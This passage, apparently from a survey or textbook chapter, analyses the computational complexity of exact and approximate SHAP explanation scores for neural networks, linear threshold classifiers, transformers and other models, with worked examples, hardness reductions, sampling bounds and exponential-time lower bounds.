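- Add two hidden neurons that are both active only when the sum of all the differences x_i − y_i is 0. For each i, add two more that test the same sum with the sign of x_i − y_i reversed.

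If all these sums are 0, subtracting one from another gives x_i = y_i for every i. The output neuron is active only if every hidden neuron is active, so the network accepts one input for each satisfying assignment and rejects every input whose copies disagree. The network needs 2n + 2 hidden neurons besides those for the clauses.

The published proof does not cover the theorem's claim of hardness under empirical distributions, because it uses the uniform distribution over all 2^n inputs, and a dataset containing all of them would be exponentially large. The switch feature from the previous section's forest construction makes it possible to prove this case. The network gets an extra hidden neuron whose only input is the switch, the dataset is a single row of −1s, and the input to be explained has every feature set to +1. The switch then has a positive score exactly when some assignment satisfies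 the formula, so computing its score is NP-hard.

### Bounded width instead of bounded depth

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz prove that exact scores for a binarized network take polynomial time for any fixed width (the number of neurons in a layer), however deep the network is. Limiting only the depth does not make exact scores feasible, because one hidden layer is enough for #P-hardness.

The algorithm works because a neuron with weights of −1 and +1 only counts inputs. If we flip each feature whose weight is −1, the neuron is active when at least R of its inputs are true. R is a whole number that depends on the bias, and the paper calls it the reified cardinality parameter. The algorithm can read the features one at a time and keep a counter for each neuron in the first hidden layer, stopping each counter at that neuron's R.

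Take a layer with two neurons, where A is active if x1 or x2 is true and B is active if x2 or x3 is true. Both have R = 1. The table shows how many settings of the features read so far lead to each state.

| Features read | Neither active | Only A | Only B | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

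If the output neuron requires both A and B, the network accepts five inputs, the same five that satisfy (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3). This count uses the earlier table of subset sums, but with a separate counter for each neuron, so the table records how the neurons behave together.

A layer of W neurons has at most (R + 1)^W states. With R = 50, this bound is 132,651 for three neurons and about 10^17 for ten. Since R can be as large as the number of features, the running time is polynomial for each fixed width, but the width appears in the exponent. Such problems belong to the class XP. If R is also fixed, the exponential factor no longer depends on the number of features, and the problem belongs to the more tractable class FPT (fixed-parameter tractable). With R = 3, the bound for ten neurons is about a million states.

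A small R does not make exact scores tractable without a limit on the width. In a monotone 2DNF formula, each AND of two variables is a neuron with R = 2, and the final OR is a neuron with R = 1. Computing exact scores is therefore #P-hard even when R never exceeds 2, if neurons may leave inputs unconnected.

The layers after the first hidden layer matter much less. They depend on the features only through which neurons in that layer are active. There are at most 2^W such patterns, so an algorithm can run the rest of the network once per pattern and store the results in a lookup table. This works even if the later layers are wide or not binarized. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz describe such a table in their appendix, although their theorem bounds the width of the whole network.

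The method also works with short whole-number weights other than −1 and +1. The counters then become running sums, and the table has one entry for each combination of sums. With long weights, the number of combinations becomes enormous, even for a single neuron. Width, depth and weight size therefore interact as follows.

| Network | Short whole-number weights | Weights of any length |
|---|---|---|
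| One neuron | Polynomial time | #P-hard |
| One hidden layer of any width, linear output | Polynomial time | #P-hard |
| First hidden layer of fixed width, any later layers | Polynomial time, with the width in the exponent | #P-hard |
| One hidden layer of any width, nonlinear output | #P-hard | #P-hard |

"Short" here means that the weights themselves, not just their number of digits, grow at most polynomially with the number of features. In the second and third rows, only the weights between the features and the first hidden layer need to be short.

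### Compiling a network into a tractable circuit

One way to explain a network exactly is to translate it into a deterministic and decomposable circuit, a process called knowledge compilation. Bertossi and León (2023) did this in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* for a binarized network that predicts whether houses in a Californian district are worth more than average. The network has 13 binary features and one hidden layer of 13 neurons.

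The translation first turns each neuron into a formula. For example, a neuron with weights −1, −1 and 1 and a bias of 0.16 is active when at least two of NOT x1, NOT x2 and x3 are true. Substituting the formulas of one layer into those of the next gives a single CNF formula for the whole network. Another program then compiles this formula into a sentential decision diagram, a type of branching diagram that converts directly into a deterministic and decomposable circuit.

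Tools that verify properties of networks usually shorten the CNF formula by adding an auxiliary variable for each neuron. Bertossi and León could not do this because a circuit with extra variables is unsuitable for computing SHAP scores. Removing the variables afterwards can also destroy determinism. Without auxiliary variables, formulas can grow exponentially from layer to layer, so the method uses a SAT solver to simplify the formulas after each step.

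For the housing network, the CNF formula had 2,391 clauses and took 1.3 hours to build. Compiling it into a circuit with 18,671 nodes took less than a second. Computing all 13 scores for 100 districts then took 4.2 minutes with the circuit and 7.7 hours by applying the SHAP definition to the network's outputs, with identical results. The formula and circuit need to be built only once, since the same circuit works for every input.

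These times overstate the benefit of compilation at this size. Thirteen binary features give only 8,192 possible inputs, so a plain table of the network's outputs would have fewer rows than the circuit has nodes. Under the uniform distribution, which the experiment used, a standard method for summing over subsets can compute the values of all 8,192 coalitions from that table with about 53,000 additions per explained input. The experiment confirms that the circuit algorithm works on a trained network, but it isn't evidence that compilation keeps circuits small.

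The worst-case guarantee is of little use here either, because the time to compile a CNF formula into a diagram grows exponentially with the formula's treewidth. The housing formula had a treewidth of 12, the highest possible for 13 variables. Bertossi and León attribute this to the hidden layer, in which every neuron takes every feature as input. Because Shapley values are hard to compute for binarized networks, no method can translate all such networks into these diagrams in polynomial time unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time.

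### Architectures designed for exact scores

Instead of translating a trained network, one can train a network whose structure makes the scores easy to read off. HarsanyiNet, which Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, introduced, does this for baseline SHAP. It is based on a formula by the economist John Harsanyi, which divides the value of a coalition into contributions I(S) from groups of features that act together. The value of a coalition, minus that of the empty coalition, is the sum of the contributions of all the groups it contains. Each group's contribution is then shared equally among its members:

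$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

For the classifier (x1 AND x2) OR (x2 AND x3) with input (1,1,1) and a baseline of zeros, the groups {x1, x2} and {x2, x3} contribute 1 each. The group {x1, x2, x3} contributes −1, because otherwise the value of the full coalition would be 2 instead of 1. The scores of x1 and x3 are each 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and the score of x2 is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. The three scores add up to 1, the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.

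With n features there are in general 2^n − 1 groups, so the formula alone doesn't reduce the computation. HarsanyiNet limits the number of groups by design. Each hidden neuron belongs to one group of features and outputs 0 if any feature in the group takes its baseline value. The network enforces this with an AND operation between the weighted sum and the ReLU, which sets a neuron to 0 if any of its input neurons is 0. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the hidden neurons, so each neuron's weighted output is its contribution to I(S) for its group. One run of the network therefore provides all the values used in the formula, and computing the scores takes about n × M further steps for M neurons.

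Chen and colleagues emphasise that the groups can be of any size. However, every group with a nonzero contribution needs at least one neuron, which limits how many such groups a network can have. For example, in an OR of 20 binary features with a baseline of zeros, all 1,048,575 groups contribute either 1 or −1, so HarsanyiNet needs more than a million neurons. An ordinary network can compute the same function with a single hidden neuron, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − … − x20).

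The guarantee also depends on the fixed baseline. If missing features are random, a neuron's inputs can vary without any of them reaching the baseline value, and the formula no longer gives the right scores. Binary features with a baseline of 0 are an exception because the network is then a sum of products of features, which in the example is x1x2 + x2x3 − x1x2x3. When the features are independent, the average of each product is the product of the averages, so SHAP scores with random features are also easy to compute. Under the uniform distribution, the example network's average output is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 3/8.

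An earlier design, ShapNet by Wang and colleagues (2021), limits the size of the groups instead. According to Chen and colleagues, it lets at most k features interact, and each run of the network takes about 2^k times as much computation, or 16 times as much at its designers' setting of k = 4. A deeper version can represent larger interactions, but its scores are not guaranteed to be exact.

A tensor train is another kind of model, taken from quantum physics, in which each feature's value selects a matrix and the output is the product of the selected matrices. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz prove that computing exact scores for tensor trains takes polynomial time, and only polylogarithmic time (a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size) with enough parallel processors. The speed-up comes from multiplying neighbouring matrices in pairs, so 1,000 features need only ten rounds. The result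 holds for the value function that pastes the coalition's values into random inputs, even if the features depend on one another, provided that their distribution is also a tensor train.

The table of counters for narrow binarized networks can be written as a tensor train, a chain of matrices in which each matrix describes how one feature moves the counters from one state to another. The size of the matrices is the number of states, which grows exponentially with the network's width. Tensor networks that don't form a chain can represent any CNF formula compactly, and computing exact Shapley scores for them is #P-hard.

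### Which architectures have a theorem?

Published theorems cover sigmoid networks and binarized networks with one hidden layer. For recurrent ReLU networks with independent features, Marzouk and colleagues prove NP-hardness by a reduction from the closest string problem, which asks whether some string differs from every string on a given list in at most k positions. They construct a network that accepts exactly the strings with this property. If no such string exists, the network's average output is 0 and the scores add up to the prediction itself, so exact scores can be used to determine whether one exists.

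The recurrent network that the same paper builds for baseline SHAP gives a stronger result. On binary inputs, that network is a linear threshold classifier, so computing its exact SHAP scores under the uniform distribution is #P-hard.

The constructions given earlier prove hardness for ordinary feed-forward ReLU networks, and the result extends to architectures that contain these networks as special cases. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of its input. If the filter copies the central value and ignores its neighbours, binary inputs pass through the filter and the ReLU unchanged, and the fully connected layers at the end can then compute any of the hard functions. A residual network adds each block's input to its output, so a block with weights of 0 passes its input on unchanged.

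A universal approximation theorem, which says that an architecture can approximate any reasonable function, is not enough for such arguments. The approximation may need exponentially many neurons, but a reduction has to construct the network in polynomial time. The approximation must also be accurate enough that rounding still gives the correct count.

The table of results in Marzouk and colleagues has no entry for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Hardness can still be inferred by simulation. Suppose that the token at position i is one of two symbols, which represent x_i = 0 and x_i = 1, and that its vector also records the position. A transformer could compute a linear threshold classifier in three steps:

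1. A feed-forward layer writes x_i into coordinate i of the vector at position i. For each coordinate j, it uses a neuron that computes ReLU(x_i + p_j − 1), where p_j is 1 if the token is at position j and 0 otherwise.
2. An attention layer with equal weights on all positions averages the vectors. Every position now holds the list (x1, …, xn)/n.
3. Another feed-forward layer multiplies coordinate i by n times its weight w_i, adds up the results, and takes the difference of two shifted ReLUs. This gives 1 if the weighted sum reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise.

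With weights 1, 2 and 3 and threshold 4, the input (1,0,1) gives the list (1/3, 0, 1/3). Multiplying its entries by 3, 6 and 9 and adding the results gives 4, so the output is ReLU(4 − 3) − ReLU(4 − 4) = 1. Since computing exact Shapley scores is #P-hard for linear threshold classifiers, it is also #P-hard for any class of transformers that includes these classifiers.

Real transformers also normalise their vectors, which rescales them by an amount that can depend on the input. Storing 1 − x_i next to every x_i, and doing the same for the output, keeps the mean and spread of the vectors the same for all binary inputs. The rescaling is then constant, and the weights can undo it. More seriously, the vectors need several coordinates per feature, so the simulation does not cover transformers whose vectors keep a fixed length while the input grows.

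## Is it easier to find one score, its sign or a ranking?

A loan applicant may only want to know how much their age counted, whether it counted against them, or whether it counted more than their income. Each question covers less than the full list of scores, so each needs its own hardness proof or fast algorithm.

Computing one score is in general no easier than computing all of them. If an algorithm works for any feature, running it once per feature gives all n scores, and Lemma 7 shows how to get a count from their sum. Some individual scores are still easy to compute. For example, a variable that does not appear in the formula always has a score of 0. For baseline scores of linear threshold classifiers, a single score can be enough to recover a count. *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024) notes that the reduction by Deng and Papadimitriou is many-one,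 which means it calls the solver only once.

Van den Broeck and colleagues also define a yes-or-no version of the problem, which asks whether a score exceeds a given threshold t. If t can be any fraction, this version is as hard as computing the score. For a yes-or-no classifier with 30 features under the uniform distribution, every score is a multiple of 1/(30! × 2^30) between −1 and 1, so 139 questions, each halving the remaining range, are enough to find the exact score.

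### The sign of a score

Asking for the sign fixes the threshold at 0, so we can no longer find the score by repeatedly halving its range. Arenas and colleagues show in the proof of their Proposition 8 that finding the sign is still hard for DNF formulas.

Let D be a DNF formula with n variables and let y be a new variable. The classifier is D OR y, and the input to explain has y = 1. If a coalition contains y, the classifier accepts whatever the other features are, so the coalition's value is 1. If it doesn't, the classifier rejects exactly when y is drawn as 0 and D is false. Under the uniform distribution, adding y therefore raises the coalition's value by half the probability that D is false, given the features already in the coalition.

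The score of y is 0 exactly when D is always true. If D is always true, every change is 0, so the score is 0. If D is false for even one input, the change for the empty coalition is positive and no other change is negative, so the score is positive.

For example, x1 OR NOT x2 is false only when x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. On the input with all three variables at 1, adding y changes v by 1/8 for the empty coalition, by 1/4 for {x2}, and by 0 for {x1} and {x1, x2}. The score of y is (1/3)(1/8) + (1/6)(1/4) = 1/12. Adding the term (NOT x1 AND x2) makes the formula always true, and the score of y drops to 0.

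Deciding whether a DNF formula is always true is co-NP-complete, because the formula is always true exactly when its negation, a CNF formula, is unsatisfiable. Testing whether a score is zero is therefore co-NP-hard.

Telling positive scores from negative ones is also hard, even when no score is zero. The following construction, which is not in the paper, shows this. Add n + 1 further variables z1, …, z(n+1), and let the classifier output D when y = 1. When y = 0, let it output 1 unless all the z variables are 1. This is still a short DNF formula:

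(y AND D) OR (NOT y AND NOT z1) OR … OR (NOT y AND NOT z(n+1)).

The input to be explained has y = 1 and every z at 0. The score of y is (p − q)/2, where p is the probability that all the z variables are 1 and q is the probability that D is false, both averaged over random orders. Since the z variables can all be 1 only if y comes before all of them in the order, p = 2^−(n+1)/(n+2). If D is always true, q is 0 and the score is positive. Otherwise, q is at least 2^−n/(n+1), which is larger than p, so the score is negative.

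This difficulty doesn't arise for monotone formulas. Switching a variable from 0 to 1 never turns their output from 1 to 0, so a variable with value 1 can't have a negative score and a variable with value 0 can't have a positive one. Variables with a score of zero are also easy to find in a monotone DNF formula. If we delete every term that contains all the variables of another term, the variables that remain are exactly those with nonzero scores.

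### Estimates within a constant factor

A relative-error guarantee means an estimate is off by at most a fixed fraction ε of the true score. Arenas and colleagues ask for a polynomial-time randomized algorithm that achieves this with probability at least 3/4. As with the power index, an estimate that meets the guarantee is zero exactly when the true score is, so the algorithm also tests whether the score is zero.

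It follows that, unless NP = RP, no such algorithm exists for DNF formulas for any ε between 0 and 1, even if the allowed error is 99 percent (Proposition 8). Karp's algorithm for estimating the number of accepted inputs doesn't help, because the score of y in D OR y depends on how often D is false. When D rejects only a few inputs, a good estimate of how many it accepts doesn't give a good estimate of how many it rejects.

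This argument fails for monotone DNF formulas, whose zeros are easy to find. Theorem 9 of Arenas and colleagues shows that relative-error estimates still cannot be computed efficiently for these formulas unless NP = RP. The theorem holds under the uniform distribution for monotone DNF formulas with at most two variables per term. They extend it to monotone 2CNF by flipping the variables and negating the formula.

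The proof uses cliques, which are sets of nodes in a graph that are all joined to one another. For a graph G, the formula θ(G) is the OR of the terms (a AND b) for every pair of nodes that are not joined. An input makes θ(G) false exactly when the nodes it sets to 1 form a clique. For example, (x1 AND x2) OR (x2 AND x3) is the formula for the graph in which only x1 and x3 are joined. Five sets of nodes give inputs that make it false: the empty set, the three single nodes and the pair {x1, x3}. The score of y in θ(G) OR y, with every variable at 1, is a weighted count of the cliques in G, which is 29/192 for this graph.

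It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a clique of m nodes from graphs whose cliques all have at most m/3 nodes. This follows from the PCP theorem, a central result on the hardness of approximation. To make the difference detectable from the score, Arenas and colleagues replace each of the n nodes with r = n² copies. They join all copies of the same node to each other, and join copies of two different nodes if the original nodes were joined. Each clique of s nodes then produces (2^r − 1)^s cliques, so a threefold difference in the size of the largest clique becomes a much larger difference in the number of cliques.

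With n = 30 and m = 9, there are 900 copies of each node. The score of y is at least 2^−18,916 if the original graph has a clique of nine nodes, and at most 2^−21,571 if no clique has more than three nodes. An estimate that is off by a constant factor would still be enough to distinguish these cases. But both scores are far too small to matter to anyone reading an explanation, so the theorem does not rule out estimates that are accurate to a few decimal places.

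### Comparing two scores

A ranking requires only comparisons, and comparing two numbers can be easier than computing either. Comparison is still hard for monotone DNF formulas with at most three variables per term, under the uniform distribution. Theorem 16 of Arenas and colleagues shows that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time randomized algorithm can decide, for every such formula, whether one given feature scores higher than another.

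The proof uses comparisons to measure an unknown score against known ones, much as a balance measures an object against standard weights. Let K(G) be the score of y in θ(G) OR y, which Theorem 9 shows is hard to estimate. The standard weights are graphs G_t on the same n nodes, with t isolated nodes and a clique on the rest. Their scores have a simple formula:

$$K(G_t) = \frac{t}{n(n+1)2^n} + \frac{1}{(t+1)2^{t+1}}$$

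For n = 8 and t = 2, 3, 4 and 5, this gives about 0.0418, 0.0158, 0.0065 and 0.0029.

To compare G with G_t, combine both graphs in one classifier,

(y AND θ(G)) OR (z AND θ(G_t)),

and explain the input with y = z = 0 and every other variable at 1. Learning that y is 0 removes the first branch. The loss is small if θ(G) is rarely true, which means that G has many cliques. Arenas and colleagues show that y scores higher than z exactly when K(G) is greater than K(G_t). The terms of θ(G) have two variables, and the extra y or z makes three.

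An algorithm can now raise t one step at a time until G outweighs G_t. K(G) then lies between two neighbouring standard weights, and their midpoint is within 90 percent of it. Theorem 9 rules out even this crude estimate, so no fast comparison algorithm can exist under the same assumption.

### Linear classifiers can be ranked by sorting

For logistic regression and linear threshold classifiers with binary features, a ranking takes only a sort, provided that the distribution is uniform. The scores have the same order as the numbers

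$$a_i = w_i\,(2x_i - 1),$$

so a_i is w_i if x_i = 1 and −w_i if x_i = 0. In other words, a_i is the amount by which the weighted sum falls when feature i switches away from its value in x. The same order applies to the probability and to the label, although the values of the scores are #P-hard to compute for both.

For the sum 10x1 + 20x2 + 30x3 − 35 and the input (0,1,1), the numbers a_i are −10, 20 and 30. The label scores are −2/24, 7/24 and 10/24, in the same order.

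The proof below is a derivation rather than a published theorem. It starts from an identity that Arenas and colleagues prove for any distribution:

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\} \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr)$$

Because all the weights are positive, it is enough to show that replacing j with i never lowers a coalition's value when a_i ≥ a_j.

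Write the model as g(weighted sum), where g is the logistic function or the threshold step. What matters is that g never decreases. Let T be the weighted sum when i, j and the features in S have their values from x and the rest are random. In S ∪ {i}, feature j is random. Half the time it agrees with x and the sum is T, and half the time it disagrees and the sum is T − a_j. In S ∪ {j}, the sum is T half the time and T − a_i otherwise. The cases with sum T cancel, which leaves

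$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,g(T - a_j) - g(T - a_i)\,].$$

If a_i ≥ a_j, then T − a_j is at least T − a_i, so the difference is never negative. The same reasoning shows that a feature with positive a_i can't have a negative score, and vice versa.

The sort orders scores from most negative to most positive. Many users rank features by absolute value instead, and sorting by |w_i| can get that ranking wrong. The classifier 1.1x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2 accepts when at least two features are 1. For the input (0,1,1), its scores are −1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, so the feature with the largest weight has the smallest score in absolute value. The sort is reliable among features whose a_i have the same sign, but it does not determine how to merge the positive and negative lists.

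### Why the features need equal probabilities

The cases with sum T cancel only because i and j have the same probability of agreeing with x. Take the classifier 2x1 + 3x2 ≥ 5, which requires both features, and the input (1,1). If x1 is 1 with probability 0.5 and x2 is 1 with probability 0.9, x1 scores 0.475 and x2 scores only 0.075. Feature x2 scores lower despite its larger weight because it was already likely to be 1.

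Another short derivation shows that changing the probability of a single feature is enough to make ranking #P-hard. Take whole numbers k1, …, km with total W, and give each a feature that selects it. Let the classifier accept when feature j is 1 and either feature i is 1 or the selected numbers add up to at least c. This is a linear threshold classifier, with weight c for i, weight W + 1 for j and threshold W + c + 1.

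Suppose the input to be explained is all ones, feature j is 0 with probability t/2, and every other feature is 0 with probability 1/2. By the identity above, i scores higher than j exactly when Q > t, where Q is the probability that the selected numbers add up to less than c, averaged over coalitions S with the identity's weights. Repeating the comparison with different values of t determines Q exactly. Subtracting Q from its value for c + 1 gives the average probability that the sum is exactly c. If all the subsets with that sum have the same size, as in the exact cover problem, each contributes the same known amount to this probability, so dividing by that amount gives the number of subsets.

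Comparing a feature's score between two classifiers is also hard. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra proved that it is PP-complete to decide which of two weighted voting games gives a player the higher power index. The class PP contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. A fast algorithm for any PP-complete problem would also give fast algorithms for every problem in #P.

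### Ties and zeros

For the probability output, two features tie only if their a_i are equal, because the logistic function is strictly increasing. A threshold function is constant on each side of its step, so features with different weights can have the same label score. For example, x1 and x2 tie in the model 10x1 + 20x2 + 30x3 − 35 on the input (1,1,1).

Detecting such ties is hard when the weights have many digits. Suppose a classifier's weights are a list of whole numbers with total 2c, plus weights of 1 and 2 for two added features, and its threshold is c + 2. On the all-ones input under the uniform distribution, the two added features have different scores exactly when some subset of the list adds up to c. For example, the scores differ for the list 1, 2, 3, because {3} adds up to 3, but tie for 1, 1, 4, because no subset does. Deciding whether such a subset exists is the partition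 problem, which is NP-complete, as Van den Broeck and colleagues note. Detecting a score of zero is also hard, because on this input a feature scores zero exactly when it is a dummy player in the corresponding voting game.

Sorting therefore ranks the label scores correctly but doesn't show which neighbours are tied. Arenas and colleagues leave open whether some natural class of yes-or-no classifiers has scores that are hard to compute but easy to compare. Linear threshold classifiers come close, since the only hard part of comparing their scores is telling whether two are tied.

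### Estimates with a fixed absolute error

An absolute-error guarantee allows the same error, such as 0.01, whatever the size of the score. For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, random sampling provides this guarantee for any product distribution. Each sample takes a random order of the features and a random input, then sets the features before i to their values in x. The model runs on this input twice, first with i left random and then with i also set to its value in x. The second output minus the first lies between −1 and 1, and its expected value is the score of i.

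Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, calculate how many samples are enough. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent bounded samples can stray from its expected value. If the samples span a range r, the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ after

$$m \ge \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

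samples. For r = 2, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 74,000 random orders. The number of features does not appear in the formula, so the figure is the same for 10 features and for 10,000. An earlier bound by Castro and colleagues relied on the central limit theorem, which is exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of samples.

For a linear classifier, the sign of a_i shows in advance whether the differences lie between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 0. The range is then 1 instead of 2, so about 18,400 orders are enough.

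Estimating all the scores together takes more samples than estimating one, but not many more. Maleki and colleagues point out that the same orders can be reused for every feature. The chance that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the number of orders needed grows with ln(2n/δ) instead of ln(2/δ). *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), which assigns Shapley values to training data, uses this step. For 100 features, about 166,000 orders keep every error below 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. Each order takes 101 runs of the model, so the total is about 17 million runs.

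Such estimates show which of two scores is larger only if the scores are far enough apart. In the example with weights 10, 20 and 30, the probability scores of x1 and x2 on the input (1,1,1) differ by 0.0025. Guaranteeing an error below half that gap takes about 4.7 million orders per feature, whereas the sort ranks them immediately.

An absolute guarantee can become a relative one if the score is known not to be too small. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) notes that a positive lower bound on the score can replace the score itself when setting the permitted error, though this requires extra samples. If the score is at least 0.1, an absolute error of 0.005 guarantees a relative error of at most 5 percent, and achieving it takes about 295,000 sampled orders. In the formulas behind Theorem 9, scores can be as small as 2^−18,916, so a relative guarantee would take an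 infeasible number of samples, even though the estimate 0 is within 0.01 of the truth.

The hardness proof for logistic regression also requires far more accuracy than sampling can provide, because it allows an error of only about 2^−(n+3) in the average output. For 30 features, reaching that accuracy for a single score would take about 5 × 10^20 random orders by Hoeffding's bound. That is over a million times the 200 trillion evaluations needed to follow the SHAP definition directly.

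## How many features can be handled exactly?

#P-hardness describes how the cost of a problem grows with its size, so it forbids nothing at a fixed small number of features. For models with at most 20 binary features, following the SHAP definition takes at most 3^20 evaluations of the model. That is a large number but a constant one, and no hardness theorem applies to it. Whether exact scores are affordable for 20, 30 or 60 features is a matter of counting steps.

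### The cost of enumeration

Averaging each coalition separately takes about 3.5 billion model evaluations for 20 binary features. Most of these are repeats, since there are only about a million different inputs.

A faster method runs the model once on each input, stores the outputs in a table and averages out one feature at a time. For feature i, it pairs the entries whose inputs differ only in feature i. In each pair, it keeps the entry whose input agrees with x on feature i and replaces the other with the average of the two. After one pass per feature, every entry holds the value of the coalition of features on which its input agrees with x.

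The table below shows the passes for the classifier (x1 AND x2) OR (x2 AND x3) and the input (1,1,1) under the uniform distribution. Each column is one input, labelled by the features it sets to 1.

| Stage | none | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1, x2 | x1, x3 | x2, x3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After x1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After x2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
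| After x3 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The last row contains the eight coalition values from the first worked example. For 20 features, 20 passes over 2^20 entries take about 21 million steps, and turning the coalition values into scores takes about as many more. For other product distributions, a weighted average replaces the plain one.

| Binary features | Separate averages (3^n) | Passes over one table (n × 2^n) | Size of the table at 8 bytes per entry |
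|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 10,240 | 8 kilobytes |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 21 million | 8 megabytes |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 32 billion | 9 gigabytes |
| 40 | 12 quintillion | 44 trillion | 9 terabytes |

An ordinary computer can handle the table for 30 features if the model is fast enough to run a billion times. At 40 features, even storing the table is a problem.

Inputs with continuous features such as income can't be listed in a finite table. For each coalition of features, SHAP software usually copies the explained input's values for those features into every row of a background sample from the dataset, then runs the model once on each resulting row. With 20 features and 100 rows, this takes 100 × 2^20, or about 105 million, model runs per explanation.

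Each score is then the average of 100 baseline scores, one for each row, so computing it takes 100 times as much computation as baseline SHAP. A row that has the same values as x for 10 of the 20 features takes less computation than others, because adding any of those 10 to a coalition changes nothing and only 1,024 different hybrids remain.

### A lower bound from a stronger assumption

All these methods take exponential time, but #P-hardness alone doesn't show that every method must. Dell, Marx and colleagues (2012) point out in *Exponential Time Complexity of the Permanent and the Tutte Polynomial* that #P-hardness doesn't distinguish between different kinds of growth beyond polynomial. Their example is the Tutte polynomial, which encodes many counting problems on graphs. Evaluating it is #P-hard even for graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges, yet an algorithm for those graphs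 runs in time exponential only in the square root of the number of vertices. If SHAP scores for n features could be computed in 2^√n steps, 400 features would take about a million steps.

Ruling this out requires a stronger assumption than the usual ones. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for 3-CNF formulas, which have three literals per clause. Under ETH, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm can decide in time 2^(cn) whether such a formula with n variables has a satisfying assignment. Dell and colleagues introduced #ETH, the same hypothesis for counting the satisfying assignments. #ETH is the safer assumption because counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

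If #ETH holds, no algorithm can compute each SHAP score of a ReLU network with n features in time 2^o(n), where o(n) stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than n. The network built earlier from a CNF formula has one feature per variable, so such an algorithm could compute all n scores and, by Lemma 7, count the formula's solutions in time 2^o(n), which contradicts #ETH. The bound is this strong because the reduction doesn't increase n. A reduction that turned n variables into n² features would exclude only algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than the square root of the number of features.

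Some authors define #ETH as the claim that no 2^o(n) algorithm exists. *Block Interpolation* (2015) notes that this definition may not be equivalent to the original, because there might be a separate algorithm for every c but no computable way to combine them into one. The SHAP argument works with either definition.

The lower bound also applies when the hidden layer is fairly small. Dell and colleagues prove that #ETH can equally be stated in terms of the number of clauses. The network has one hidden neuron per clause, so #ETH implies that exact scores cannot be computed in time 2^o(W), where W is the number of hidden neurons. The earlier method for narrow networks, which keeps a counter for each neuron, needs at most 2^W states here because each clause is either satisfied or not. Under #ETH, that method is therefore optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

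Computing exact Shapley values takes exponential time even for the monotone 2CNF networks, in which each hidden neuron reads two features, if ETH also holds for randomized algorithms. Dell and colleagues prove this lower bound, under the same assumption, for counting the independent sets of a graph, which are sets of nodes with no edge between them. The nodes outside an independent set form a vertex cover, so a graph has as many vertex covers as independent sets.

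A similar bound holds for baseline SHAP, although Lemma 7 doesn't apply to it. If we add a switch feature to the 3-CNF network, as in the earlier forest construction, its baseline SHAP score is positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Computing that score in time 2^o(n) would therefore contradict ETH.

None of these results determines the constant c. The fastest algorithm for counting 3-CNF solutions that Dell and colleagues cite takes about 1.6423^n steps. For 20 variables, that is roughly 20,000 steps, compared with about a million for checking every assignment. An algorithm that computed SHAP scores in 1.1^n steps would be compatible with #ETH and would need only about 14,000 steps for 100 features, but nobody knows of such an algorithm for general networks.

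### Splitting a linear threshold classifier into halves

For linear threshold classifiers, a technique that Horowitz and Sahni introduced halves the exponent of the running time, however long the weights are. Klinz and Woeginger adapted it to voting games. *Generating functions partitioning algorithm for computing power indices in weighted voting games* (Meglicki, 2010) describes the steps: split the features into two halves, list every sum that each half can produce, sort the lists, and match them against each other.

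For a linear classifier with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 and threshold 5, the first two features can together contribute 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the last two can contribute 0, 3, 4 or 7.

| Sum from the first half | Needed from the second half | Second-half sums that are enough | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | at least 4 | 4, 7 | 2 |
| 2 | at least 3 | 3, 4, 7 | 3 |
| 3 | at least 2 | 3, 4, 7 | 3 |

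The classifier accepts 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 of the 16 inputs. As the sum from the first half rises, the amount needed from the second half falls, so the cut-off in the second list moves in only one direction and one pass through each list is enough. For 40 features, each list has about a million entries, compared with about a trillion inputs. For 60 features, each list has about a billion entries. For 100 features, each would have about 10^15, which is too many to process in practice.

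Meglicki uses the method to compute the Banzhaf index, but it also gives exact SHAP scores. If each entry is stored with the probability of its half of the input, the same matching yields the classifier's average output under any product distribution. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that one score can be computed from 2n such averages, so each score takes about 2^(n/2) steps times a small power of n.

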